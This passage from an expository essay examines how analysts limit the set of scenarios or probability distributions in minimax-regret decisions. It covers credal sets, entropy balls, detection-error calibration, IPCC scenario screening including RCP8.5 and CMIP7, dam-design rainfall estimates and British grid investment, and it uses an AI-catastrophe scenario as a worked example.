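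A different coverage level would not change the regret ranking in this example, because widening the range equally on both sides of 3 always leaves the linear policy with the larger maximum regret. In other problems the level could determine which policy is chosen, and 90 per cent is a convention. Eisenhauer and colleagues also have a practical reason for limiting the range. They apply the method to a model of young men's education and careers. Solving the model once can take several minutes and estimation requires thousands of solutions, so they can't search every possible set of parameters.

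Cutoffs based on confidence sets come closest to avoiding anyone's opinion about what is likely. Suppose a type of accident has not happened in 60 comparable and independent years. A standard 95 per cent confidence limit puts its yearly probability at no more than about 5 per cent, and an analyst could use that figure as e. The 95 per cent describes how often the procedure gives a correct ceiling, so using it does not commit the analyst to a 95 per cent chance that this ceiling is correct. But someone has to judge that the years are comparable, and the government in the AI example cannot calculate a limit for C this way because it has no record of earlier transitions to advanced AI.

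### Too many distributions or too few

Without such a record, an analyst might try to avoid arbitrary judgments by admitting every distribution. That brings back ordinary minimax regret and makes learning impossible. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. Someone who knows nothing else admits every probability from 0 to 1 that all are green. These probabilities can be treated as the opinions of a committee, with each member holding one. Each green marble drawn and put back multiplies a member's odds by ten, so a member who began at 50 per cent moves to 91 per cent after one draw. But other members began at one in a billion, one in a trillion, and so on without limit. Even after four billion green marbles in a row, the committee's range still runs from 0 to 1, and this remains a problem if exactly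 0 and exactly 1 are excluded at the start.

The same thing would happen to the government. If it admits every distribution, it chooses Heavy. Suppose it then receives reassuring evidence that is ten times less likely if C is coming than if A or B is. The ceiling on C's probability stays at 100 per cent, so the government still chooses Heavy, as it would after any amount of reassuring evidence that did not rule C out. A government that started with a ceiling of 60 per cent would also choose Heavy at first, but the same evidence would lower its ceiling to 13 per cent and it would switch to Moderate.

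In 2010 the philosopher James Joyce, who defends credal sets as the right response to thin evidence, accepted the failure to learn. In his view, people who know nothing about a coin's bias also don't know how they should react when it lands heads, since "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views". The failure didn't trouble the statistician Peter Walley either. He thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state of mind that nobody should expect to be useful in practice, but that a set that is only close to complete ignorance can lead to reasonable conclusions.

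Rinard argues that complete openness is the wrong response to ignorance. Someone should be more confident of drawing green from an urn known to hold only green marbles than from a mystery urn. This requires every probability function in the set representing that person's confidence to give green a lower probability for the mystery urn, so none of them can give green a probability of 1 there.

A narrower range does not by itself make learning possible. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, consider a coin whose chance of heads is between 25 and 75 per cent. If each committee member is certain of one value in that range, no run of flips changes anyone's forecast. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that it is not enough for members to keep an open mind about every possible bias, because some will still be too stubborn.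 Suppose a member's prior opinion is as firm as if it were based on a million earlier flips, 700,000 of them heads. That member expects heads with a probability of 70 per cent, and after 500 heads in 1,000 real flips the forecast is still 69.98 per cent. Vallinder shows that, whatever the coin does, every number in the starting range will be some member's exact forecast afterwards.

Learning becomes possible once the analyst also limits how stubborn the prior opinions can be. Suppose every member's prior opinion carries the weight of two imaginary flips, and the members differ only in how they divide those flips between heads and tails. Their forecasts for the first real flip cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, which is close to complete ignorance. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, they all lie between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent. If the opinions carried the weight of 100 flips, the range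 would be about 45 to 55 per cent. The analyst has to choose this weight, since the flips do not determine it, and the choice matters most when data are scarce, which is when planners turn to minimax regret.

Vallinder argues that if the set contains every distribution compatible with the evidence, then almost any claim that the evidence neither proves nor refutes keeps a probability range of 0 to 1 forever. Narrowing the set makes learning possible but goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's complaint about exact probabilities. Another option is to discard the distributions that gave a low probability to what then happened. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, and that the set may end up empty. He finds it more promising to give the distributions different weights. Otherwise, he thinks, defenders of credal sets must admit that the starting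 set is largely subjective.

This concession weakens the defenders' case less than it may seem to. As Vallinder says, any view that permits learning has to go beyond the evidence, and credal sets let people go less far beyond it than exact probabilities do. The philosopher Seamus Bradley makes the stronger claim that some credal sets work better than single distributions for learning from evidence and for ignoring irrelevant differences in how a problem is presented.

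A range still needs an exact boundary, and Rinard doubts that anyone's state of mind determines where it lies. She recommends reading a range only as a claim that the numbers outside it are wrong, with no claim about the numbers inside. Several ranges can then be accurate at once, some more informative than others. This is a sensible way to describe beliefs, but it creates a difficulty for minimax expected regret. If a ceiling of 50 per cent on the chance of C is accurate, so is a ceiling of 60 per cent. The rule selects Moderate under the first ceiling and Heavy under the second, so the government must use the tightest ceiling it can defend.

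How low the probability ceiling must be depends on the decision. With the original losses, an adviser who recommends Moderate need only defend the claim that catastrophe is no more likely than not. If C were ten times as bad, the same recommendation would require a ceiling below 5 per cent, and the adviser would need a much better reason for setting it there.

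## Cutoffs set by distance from a baseline model

An adviser can also defend a ceiling by starting from a forecast and asking how wrong it might be. Central and commercial banks usually have a model for everyday work, although their staff know that it is only an approximation. This baseline model gives the scenarios a single probability distribution. The analyst keeps only the distributions within a chosen distance of the baseline. The result is again a credal set, but the baseline and the distance determine the ceiling for C, so nobody has to choose it directly.

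### Relative entropy and the entropy ball

The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, which statisticians also call Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the baseline gives scenario s the probability q(s) and an alternative gives it p(s), the relative entropy of the alternative is

D(p, q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s) / q(s)), where the sum runs over the scenarios.

The relative entropy D is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Each logarithm compares the probabilities that the two distributions give a scenario, and D is the alternative's average advantage in predicting scenarios if the alternative is correct. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. An entropy ball is the set of all distributions whose relative entropy from the baseline is at most a fixed amount, the radius.

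Suppose the government's baseline gives C a probability of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally between A and B. Raising C to 10 per cent and reducing A and B in proportion gives a relative entropy of 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or 0.1445 nats. A ball of that radius around the baseline therefore caps C at 10 per cent. If the baseline gave C 5 per cent, the same radius would cap it at about 20 per cent.

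Relative entropy depends on which distribution is the baseline, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. An alternative of 1 per cent is only 0.071 nats from a baseline of 10 per cent. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, take the average under the alternative, as in the formula above, because relative entropy then measures the expected loss from using an approximate model when the alternative is true. They also prove that, within a broad family of measures, only relative entropy gives the same worst-case distribution whether the analyst processes the data all at once or in batches. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, consider relative entropy the most versatile measure but know of no axioms that single it out for measuring risk.

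### A hard limit or a penalty

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought entropy balls into macroeconomics from control engineering in the early 2000s. Their *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes two ways of using relative entropy. One is a hard limit, where the analyst judges each option by its highest expected loss inside the ball and ignores everything outside it. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a model of how people with limited attention make decisions, uses such a limit around a benchmark prior, with relative entropy as one of several possible measures.

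With a penalty, the analyst considers distributions at any distance but counts the distant ones for less. Let ξ be the penalty in points of loss per nat. The score of an option c is then

max [Σ p(s) L(c, s) − ξ D(p, q)] = ξ ln Σ q(s) exp(L(c, s)/ξ), where the maximum runs over all distributions p.

The decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest score. When ξ is very large, the score is almost equal to the expected loss under the baseline. As ξ approaches zero, the score approaches the option's largest loss among scenarios with positive probability under the baseline.

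With a baseline of 1 per cent for C and a penalty of 5 points per nat, Moderate scores 8.7 and Heavy 11.1. If the penalty falls to 4 points, Moderate's score rises to 12.0 while Heavy's stays at 11.1, so the government switches to Heavy. At that penalty, Moderate's worst-case distribution gives C a probability of 91 per cent and lies 3.9 nats from the baseline. Heavy's lies only 0.03 nats away, because moving further would add little to its loss. Watson and Holmes show that for any single option each penalty matches exactly one radius. But the same penalty can match very different radii for different options, as it does here.

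Hansen and Sargent often start from a hard limit and then work with a fixed penalty, which Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, call "a subtle switch". Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, give a reason for it. They study decisions over many periods and want plans that the decision maker will still be willing to follow in later periods. One way to guarantee this is to enlarge the entropy ball until it meets a technical condition, but the enlarged set then contains alternatives at every distance from the baseline, so the limit no longer cuts anything off. A penalty avoids this problem and has no sharp cutoff, though the analyst still has to choose its size.

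Both forms minimise the worst expected loss, an approach that Svensson and the economist Christopher Sims have criticised, and neither uses regret.

### The same ball with regret

An analyst who prefers minimax expected regret can search the same ball for each option's highest expected regret. The choice of rule matters as much as it did with a simple ceiling. With a baseline of 1 per cent for C, the rule that minimises the worst expected loss switches from Moderate to Heavy at a radius of 0.95 nats. The switch comes at 1.90 nats if regret is measured before averaging and at 2.72 nats if it is measured after.

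Operations researchers call this approach distributionally robust regret optimisation. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate its appeal with a newspaper seller who pays 0.10 for each paper and sells it for 2. In the baseline, demand averages 100 papers with a standard deviation of 10. The seller would order about 117 papers if they trusted the baseline, and about 112 if they guarded against the lowest expected profit within a certain distance of it. The larger order does better for many of the bell-shaped demand distributions within that distance, and its advantage in those cases is much larger than its disadvantage in the others. A missed sale costs this seller far more than an unsold paper, so a seller using a regret rule can end up ordering more as the allowed distance grows. With a thin profit margin, the seller would order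 less as it grows.

Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that for one class of problems with quadratic losses, the option that is best under the baseline also minimises regret at every radius, so the radius doesn't affect the choice. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) measures regret by comparing a controller with one that knows every future disturbance in advance. It notes that minimising regret can give more balanced performance across the set of distributions than minimising the worst expected cost, but may raise that worst expected cost.

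Even a small neighbourhood around the baseline model can allow rare events that dominate the result. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) studies minimax regret over neighbourhoods defined by relative entropy. It compares the common method of choosing whatever would have done best on past data with a truncated version of that method. The two methods can behave identically in the usual large-sample approximation but have different maximum expected regrets, because the neighbourhood allows rare events that the approximation misses.

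### How much the baseline decides

The table shows how the treatment of C depends on its baseline probability, with the remaining probability always split equally between A and B. The third column uses regret measured before averaging.

| Baseline probability of C | Ceiling on C at 0.1445 nats | Radius at which Heavy replaces Moderate | Radius at which C can be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
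| 1% | 10% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 1.7% | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 1.0% | 10.6 | 20.7 |
| Zero | 0 | None | None |

The last column follows from Breuer and Csiszár's proof that once the radius reaches minus the logarithm of the worst outcome's baseline probability, the ball contains a distribution that makes that outcome certain.

At a radius of 0.1445 nats, cutting C's baseline probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the ceiling only from 1.7 to 1.0 per cent. Cutting the baseline probability to zero removes C altogether. Any distribution that gives C some weight then has infinite relative entropy, so no finite radius brings C back. A penalty doesn't bring it back either, because the term for C disappears from the sum.

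The choice of baseline therefore rules out many scenarios before anyone chooses a radius. Someone who builds a forecasting model from a century of economic data may not include any variable that could represent an AI catastrophe. The model then gives C a probability of zero, even if the modeller never considered the question and wouldn't call C impossible.

Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge the objection that a cutoff on relative entropy can't include outcomes outside the baseline. For example, they ask whether a bank that models defaults with a continuous distribution can be sure that the true distribution isn't discrete. They don't regard this as a serious obstacle in practice, because the analyst can add distributions whose expected values are close to those already in the ball, which hardly changes the measured risk. This answer works for their example but not for C, because adding C could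 change the expected losses a great deal.

Fiechtner and Blanchet use the Wasserstein distance, which allows models to include outcomes that the baseline omits. It measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest form, if C lies ten units from B, moving 1 per cent of the probability from B to C produces a distribution 0.1 units from the baseline, even if the baseline gave C no probability. The analyst must still think of C, and must also decide how far it lies from A and B.

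Allowing new outcomes, as the Wasserstein distance does, can also be a drawback. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proposes adding relative entropy to the Wasserstein distance because unlikely extremes can make robust plans too cautious. Relative entropy becomes infinite when a model puts any weight on an outcome outside the reference distribution, so the combined measure excludes such outcomes. This is sensible if the data show that they can't happen, but if they are missing because nobody has modelled them, the plan ignores a risk that remains.

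Analysts can also add specific models that worry them. An ordinary entropy ball contains a vast number of vaguely specified alternatives, but in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2016) found it inconvenient for including particular ones. They therefore stretched the set toward specific models, such as one in which economic growth is more persistent than in the baseline. The analyst then has to judge which models to add, as well as which baseline and radius to use.

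Breuer and Csiszár prove that if the baseline's probabilities for large losses fall too slowly as the losses grow, as they do under many power laws, the worst expected loss is unlimited in an entropy ball of any radius above zero. Somebody therefore has to set an upper bound on losses, as with a simple ceiling on probability. Watson and Holmes assume such a bound, and suggest that the size of the American economy could serve for any person or organisation. That may be reasonable for a bank, but the possible losses in C could be larger than one country's economy.

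### Choosing the radius by detection error

Breuer and Csiszár say that the radius "has to be chosen by hand". Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, wanted a less arbitrary method, and asked which alternatives a statistician would struggle to tell from the baseline. They imagine observations that came from either the baseline or an alternative, and a statistician who picks the model under which those observations are more probable. The statistician can wrongly choose the alternative when the baseline is true, or the baseline when the alternative is true. The average of these two error rates is the detection error probability. A high value means that the two models are hard to tell apart from the data, so the alternative remains plausible.

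Suppose that under the baseline each observation follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the alternative raises the mean to d. With T independent observations, the statistician compares the sample average with d/2, the point halfway between the two means. The sample average has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so each error has probability

Φ(−d√T/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. If the analyst keeps alternatives with an error of at least 10 per cent, then d can be as large as 0.26 with 100 observations and 1.28 with only four. The relative entropy of the whole sample at the boundary is 3.28 nats in both cases, but the smaller sample spreads it over fewer observations and so allows each one to differ more from the baseline.

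With no observations, the formula gives Φ(0), or 50 per cent, for every d. The statistician can only guess, so every alternative passes and the test provides no cutoff. This is the government's situation with C. Seeing how one transition to advanced AI turned out wouldn't help the statistician much. With a baseline of 1 per cent for C, a 10 per cent threshold would still admit probabilities of up to 81 per cent, which is enough for minimax expected regret to choose Heavy. The government also has to decide before that observation arrives, so the worst of the alternatives that nobody can yet test determine its decision, as they would without a cutoff.

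The method also depends on how the analyst weights the two errors. Anderson and colleagues weight each error rate by one half, which gives the overall chance of a mistake for someone who considers the baseline and the alternative equally likely before seeing the data. An analyst who gave the baseline a weight of 90 per cent and the alternative 10 per cent could ignore the data, always choose the baseline, and be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Any useful data would push the error lower, so no alternative would pass a 10 per cent threshold. An analyst can defend equal weights as a convention for measuring how informative the data are, without believing that the models are equally likely, but the size of the set still depends on that convention and on the 10 per cent threshold.

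In practice, researchers often apply the test to a penalty. In the procedure Balter and Pelsser describe, researchers choose a penalty, find the worst-case model for their decision, and calculate that model's detection error. If they could easily tell from the data that the model is wrong, it is too extreme, and they try a larger penalty. The acceptable penalty can therefore differ between decisions with the same baseline and data. Hansen and Sargent, following Good, also ask whether the worst-case model is itself plausible.

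An analyst can avoid choosing a radius by reporting how large it must be to change the recommendation. Watson and Holmes suggest plotting the options' expected losses, or the differences between them, against the radius to find where another option could become better. The government could announce that Moderate remains its choice up to 1.90 nats from a baseline of 1 per cent. This is more informative than a recommendation alone, but the reader still has to judge whether 1.90 nats is a lot. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) suggests that the radius is hard to calibrate partly because such neighbourhoods are "rather abstract objects", and concludes that calibration can only be done case by case.

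### Bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose under bad conditions. Under international guidance, the scenarios should be plausible as well as severe, and should suggest ways to reduce risk. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) proposed a systematic way to find such scenarios and illustrated it with adjustable-rate loans in domestic and foreign currencies.

In a later paper, *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (2013), Breuer and Csiszár criticise tests that use a few handpicked scenarios, because these can miss dangerous possibilities or include ones too implausible to be useful. They instead search an entropy ball for the distribution with the highest expected loss. They call each distribution a "mixed scenario" because it combines many possible outcomes instead of describing one. They apply the method to investment portfolios, default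 rates, correlations and macroeconomic stress tests.

The worst-case distribution multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the bank's losses follow a bell curve, this shifts the whole curve toward larger losses. A radius of 0.1445 nats raises the expected loss by 0.54 standard deviations, and quadrupling the radius doubles the increase. Setting a single radius replaces choosing individual scenarios, which makes it harder for a bank to leave out the scenario that would hurt it most. The search can't find a danger to which the baseline gives zero probability, although a person picking scenarios by hand might think of it.

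Regulators haven't settled on one measure of plausibility. In the European Central Bank's Macroprudential Bulletin, Vallotto (2025) presents two families of indicators for judging the severity and plausibility of the adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests. One is backward-looking and compares a scenario with historical patterns, and the other is forward-looking.

### Models that a future test could not tell apart

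Balter and Pelsser also use a statistical test to set the radius, but they apply it to imagined future data. They accept using past data to build the baseline, but argue that it isn't enough to make a decision robust. Their method fixes the set of alternatives before considering any particular decision, so the radius doesn't depend on the investment problem.

An investor first chooses the two error rates, commonly a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the baseline and a 20 per cent chance of failing to detect a true alternative. The investor then chooses T, the number of years the baseline's structure should remain stable. An alternative is indistinguishable from the baseline if a test after T years would have less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. This limits the change in the average trend to 2.48/√T, in units of yearly volatility.

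For shares with a yearly volatility of 16 per cent, a horizon of 25 years allows the expected return to differ from the baseline by about 8 percentage points a year in either direction. A horizon of one year allows about 40 points. The limit grows without bound as the horizon shrinks toward zero, because a detection test with no observations can't rule out any alternative. An investor who expects the economy to change soon therefore has to consider more alternatives, which is sensible, but the investor can't learn from the data how soon the change will come.

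The relative entropy over the whole horizon is at most 3.08 nats, however long the horizon is. Balter and Pelsser derived this figure for continuously changing quantities such as share prices, so applying it to a one-off event like C is only an illustration. With a baseline of 5 per cent for C, a ball of 3.08 nats would include distributions that make C certain. With a baseline of 1 per cent, the highest probability of C in the ball would be 78 per cent. Minimax expected regret, with regret measured before averaging, would select Heavy in both cases. With a baseline of one in a million, the highest probability would be about 26 per cent and the rule would select Moderate. The selection changes at a baseline of about one in 850, so even if conventional error rates set the radius, the advisers would still have to agree on whether the probability of C is above or below that figure.

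## Cutoffs set by expert judgment

Advisers who can't agree on a probability for C may let a panel decide whether to keep it on the list. In expert screening, a panel, an author team or an agency drops the scenarios it judges implausible. This requires no formula, data or baseline model. The panel's decision can still determine the policy, as a vote to remove C would, whatever the members' reasons.

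Experts may leave out a scenario because they think it is physically impossible or very unlikely. They may also leave it out for reasons unrelated to its likelihood, such as that it falls outside their instructions or that they have no computer time left to run it.

### Forty scenarios and no probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004) that the scenario writers used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions. The writers argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the results, and that the full range of scenarios best described the uncertainty.

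They had still limited that range by leaving out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios at the edges of the published literature. They also left out new climate policies because their instructions excluded them, not because they judged such policies unlikely. Most industrial countries had already signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climate scientist Schneider (2001) objected that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the practical argument that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably supply their own, without using the established techniques for controlling bias in subjective judgments.

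Two months later, two of the scenario writers replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Lempert and colleagues later developed this argument. The social and economic forces behind emissions depend on one another and may change over time, so the past is a weak guide to their probabilities. Decision-makers also tend to believe the experts whose probabilities fit their own values and priorities. If the experts' distribution is wrong, a policy based on it may concentrate resources too narrowly.

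Schneider's prediction came true within weeks. On 20 July 2001, climate modellers published a probabilistic forecast of warming. They noted that the IPCC had not assigned probabilities to its scenarios, so they treated 35 of them as equally likely.

Equal weights depend on how the scenario writers have divided up the future, so they aren't neutral. If A, B and C each have a probability of one third, Heavy has the lowest expected loss, at 10.7 against 11.7 for Moderate. Suppose the panel now splits slow progress into two versions with the same losses, and a user gives each of the four scenarios a probability of one quarter. Moderate's expected loss becomes 9.5 and Heavy's 11, so the choice changes without any new information about AI. Minimax regret would choose Heavy both times, because a duplicate scenario doesn't change any option's largest regret. Equal weights may also misrepresent what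 experts believe. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and Bosetti, 2019) bases the conclusion in its title on subjective expert assessments.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that working without agreed probabilities still involves subjective judgment. In their approach, analysts start with the available policies, test each across a large collection of scenarios, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They still have to choose the simulation models and the range of inputs, and in all but the simplest problems they can't include every plausible option. Lempert and colleagues call the approach "more subjective" in many respects, because people must decide explicitly which futures they will remain vulnerable to.

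They recommend that reviewers of such an analysis ask which plausible models, parameter values and strategies it has neglected. In their view, this question gives analysts a reason to look for more ways a policy could fail, whereas forecasters are rewarded for reducing uncertainty, which may lead them to underestimate it. That is an advantage, but reviewers still have to decide which of the neglected models are plausible.

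### The dispute over RCP8.5

The highest of the new scenarios in the IPCC's 2013 report was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario's developers placed it at around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. That percentile depends on which scenarios modellers have chosen to publish, so it doesn't mean that emissions had a 10 per cent chance of being higher. A team could lower RCP8.5's rank by publishing a dozen higher scenarios. Many users nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which Hausfather and colleagues blame partly on poor communication between energy modellers and climate scientists.

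The early criticism of RCP8.5 was about whether it was possible. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, in which coal use rises fivefold and factories turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued instead in *Nature* that RCP8.5 was highly unlikely, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. They also asked the IPCC to give its emissions scenarios probabilities, which revived Schneider's side of the old dispute.

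Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios and that the IPCC should also consider lower ones. But they rejected a single set of probabilities, which they thought could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. They wanted planners to consider unlikely scenarios as well as likely ones, because flood defences take a long time to plan and may last more than 50 years. They recommended taking early steps that leave room to change course, and agreeing in advance on warning signs that would trigger the next step. On this view, a scenario's consequences can justify keeping it even when everyone considers it improbable.

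Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in August 2020. They reported that its cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the actual total, and judged its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that actual fossil-fuel emissions were already falling below those in the scenario. Even a good match over 15 years is weak evidence about 2100, because emissions scenarios differ little at first and separate later.

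In 2022 Roger Pielke Jr., Matthew Burgess and Justin Ritchie screened the IPCC's scenarios quantitatively, keeping those whose growth in fossil-fuel emissions was closest to the growth observed since 2005 and to the International Energy Agency's projections up to 2050. The scenarios they kept led to between 2 and 3°C of warming by 2100, with a median of 2.2°C. Their method resembles a cutoff set by distance from a baseline model, with the agency's projections as part of the baseline. It selects futures close to current expectations and so removes most surprises, whether or not anyone has shown them to be very unlikely. Pielke and colleagues acknowledged that their subset did not cover every possible course of emissions.

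### The scenarios that replaced it

Every six or seven years, climate-modelling groups run a common set of scenarios, which the IPCC then uses in its reports. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest set. Work on it began with a meeting in Reading in June 2023 and included reviews by an advisory group of about 80 people and by the public. None of the seven new scenarios is equivalent to SSP5-8.5, which had replaced RCP8.5 in the previous round. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends.

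The new top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments abandon existing climate policies. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares High with its predecessors by running them all through the same simple climate model.

| Highest scenario | Main IPCC report that used it | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2007 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
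| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Next report | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

High's annual carbon dioxide emissions reach 55 billion tonnes in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5.

Van Vuuren and colleagues state this cutoff in terms of likelihood, defining plausible scenarios as those with "a non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They set no numerical threshold, and consider a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the project's purposes. They also suggest that a plausible scenario should have a causal pathway consistent with current scientific understanding. Yet they decline to assign probabilities to the seven scenarios, because that would require methods and subjective judgments that researchers do not widely share. They say only that the highest and lowest scenarios are probably less likely than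 those in between.

The team therefore judges likelihood when choosing which scenarios to list, but hardly compares the likelihood of those it lists. This may be reasonable, since it's easier to agree that a scenario is very unlikely than on how likely each of six or seven credible ones is. But anyone who applies minimax regret to these scenarios relies on the judgment that excluded SSP5-8.5, and can't check it against a stated threshold.

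Van Vuuren and colleagues also had reasons for exclusion unrelated to likelihood. Climate models take so much computing time that the project could include only a few scenarios. All seven leave out the economic damage from climate change, although nobody expects it to be zero. Other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their plausibility judgments are conditional on there being no such damage. This matters most for High, whose emissions are plausible if the economy of a world more than 3°C warmer is as productive as it would have been without the warming.

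The same cutoff can also exclude scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues don't name. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, writes that SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous round, was also declared implausible in the new set. The passage by Van Vuuren and colleagues mentions only SSP5-8.5, but Pielke's reading follows from the design. Hausfather calculates that High emits about three quarters as much carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100 as SSP3-7.0, so if High is as high as emissions can plausibly go, SSP3-7.0 must be too high.

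A planner should also be careful about what has been excluded. The project screened emissions, but a coastal engineer needs to know about warming and sea level. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* stresses that warming above 4°C remains possible. Hausfather gives the Medium scenario, which freezes policies as of 2025, a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. An engineer would therefore be wrong to stop planning for 4°C because SSP5-8.5 was dropped. Of its two main uncertainties, the analysis also assigns probabilities only to the climate's response to emissions, not to the emissions themselves.

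Experts disagree about whether RCP8.5 became implausible or always was. Hausfather and colleagues think both are partly right. In their view, emissions were never particularly likely to triple by 2100, but in 2011 they could still have doubled. The central estimate for 2100 under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5, and they attribute only about 0.7°C of this to progress in policy and technology. The rest reflects the choice of an extreme scenario for comparison. They stress that nobody can know the exact division, since it depends on what would have happened without that progress. President Trump welcomed the change with "GOOD RIDDANCE", as Eos reported in *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, and described it as an admission that the projections had been wrong. When a scenario has no stated probability, critics can easily read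 it as a failed forecast.

### The largest possible rainstorm

For decades, American engineers have designed dams above towns to survive the worst flood that could happen, using an estimate called probable maximum precipitation. Its traditional definition is the greatest depth of rain physically possible over an area of a given size, at a particular place and time of year, in a given number of hours. Meteorologists originally called it "maximum possible precipitation" and changed the name to acknowledge that their estimates were uncertain, without giving a numerical probability.

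To estimate the probable maximum precipitation, meteorologists start with the largest storms on record. They increase each storm's rainfall to what it might have been if the air had held as much moisture as it ever does in that place and season. If a storm dropped 400 millimetres of rain from air containing 50 millimetres of water, and the maximum for that place and season is 60, the adjusted rainfall is 480 millimetres. They also move storms on the map, so that a dam's design can account for a storm that struck a neighbouring valley. Experts have to decide how far each storm can move and whether the mountains in its new position would change it.

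Under the traditional definition, engineers leave out larger storms because they believe those storms are impossible. If that were true and the estimate were accurate, nobody would need a probability to exclude them, just as Bellman's hiker needs none to exclude roads that don't touch the one-mile circle.

In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies recommended abandoning this definition. It proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, for a specified climate period. The committee did not think science supported a known upper limit on rainfall. The climate period matters because warmer air can hold more moisture, so an estimate based on past storms may become too low. In the longer term, the committee wanted scientists to use detailed climate models to simulate enough extreme storms to estimate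 these probabilities.

The cutoff would then be a probability threshold, but regulators would still have to choose the number, because the proposed definition doesn't quantify "extremely low". Australian engineers have used numbers for much longer. In their guidance, they estimate the yearly probability of the probable maximum precipitation at about one in 10 million for small catchments, rising to about one in 10,000 for the largest. They warn that these estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

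A probability threshold also forces regulators to say whose risk they mean. The United States has about 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of receiving more rain than its design allows, and the storms were independent, the chance of this happening to at least one dam within 50 years would be about 55 per cent. Neighbouring dams often share a storm, which lowers this figure, and a dam can survive more rain than its design allows. Still, an event that is negligible for one town can be fairly likely for a national regulator. The old definition hid this problem because it treated such storms as impossible, however many similar dams there were.

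### Least worst regret on the British grid

Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret, which it called "least worst regret", to recommend investments in the transmission network. From 2016 it published an annual assessment of proposals such as new power lines. A line costs money to build, but without it the operator may have to pay wind farms in Scotland to switch off when the existing lines are full. For each proposal that needed an immediate decision, the operator used the rule to compare going ahead with waiting a year, across four official Future Energy Scenarios.

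Suppose that starting a power line now would waste £10 million if few wind farms are built, and that waiting would cost £40 million in the scenario with the most wind farms but no more than £5 million in the other three. Under the rule, the operator should start now, but should wait if it removes the scenario with the most wind farms. The people who write the energy scenarios can therefore determine whether the operator starts the line now, even if they never discuss the line.

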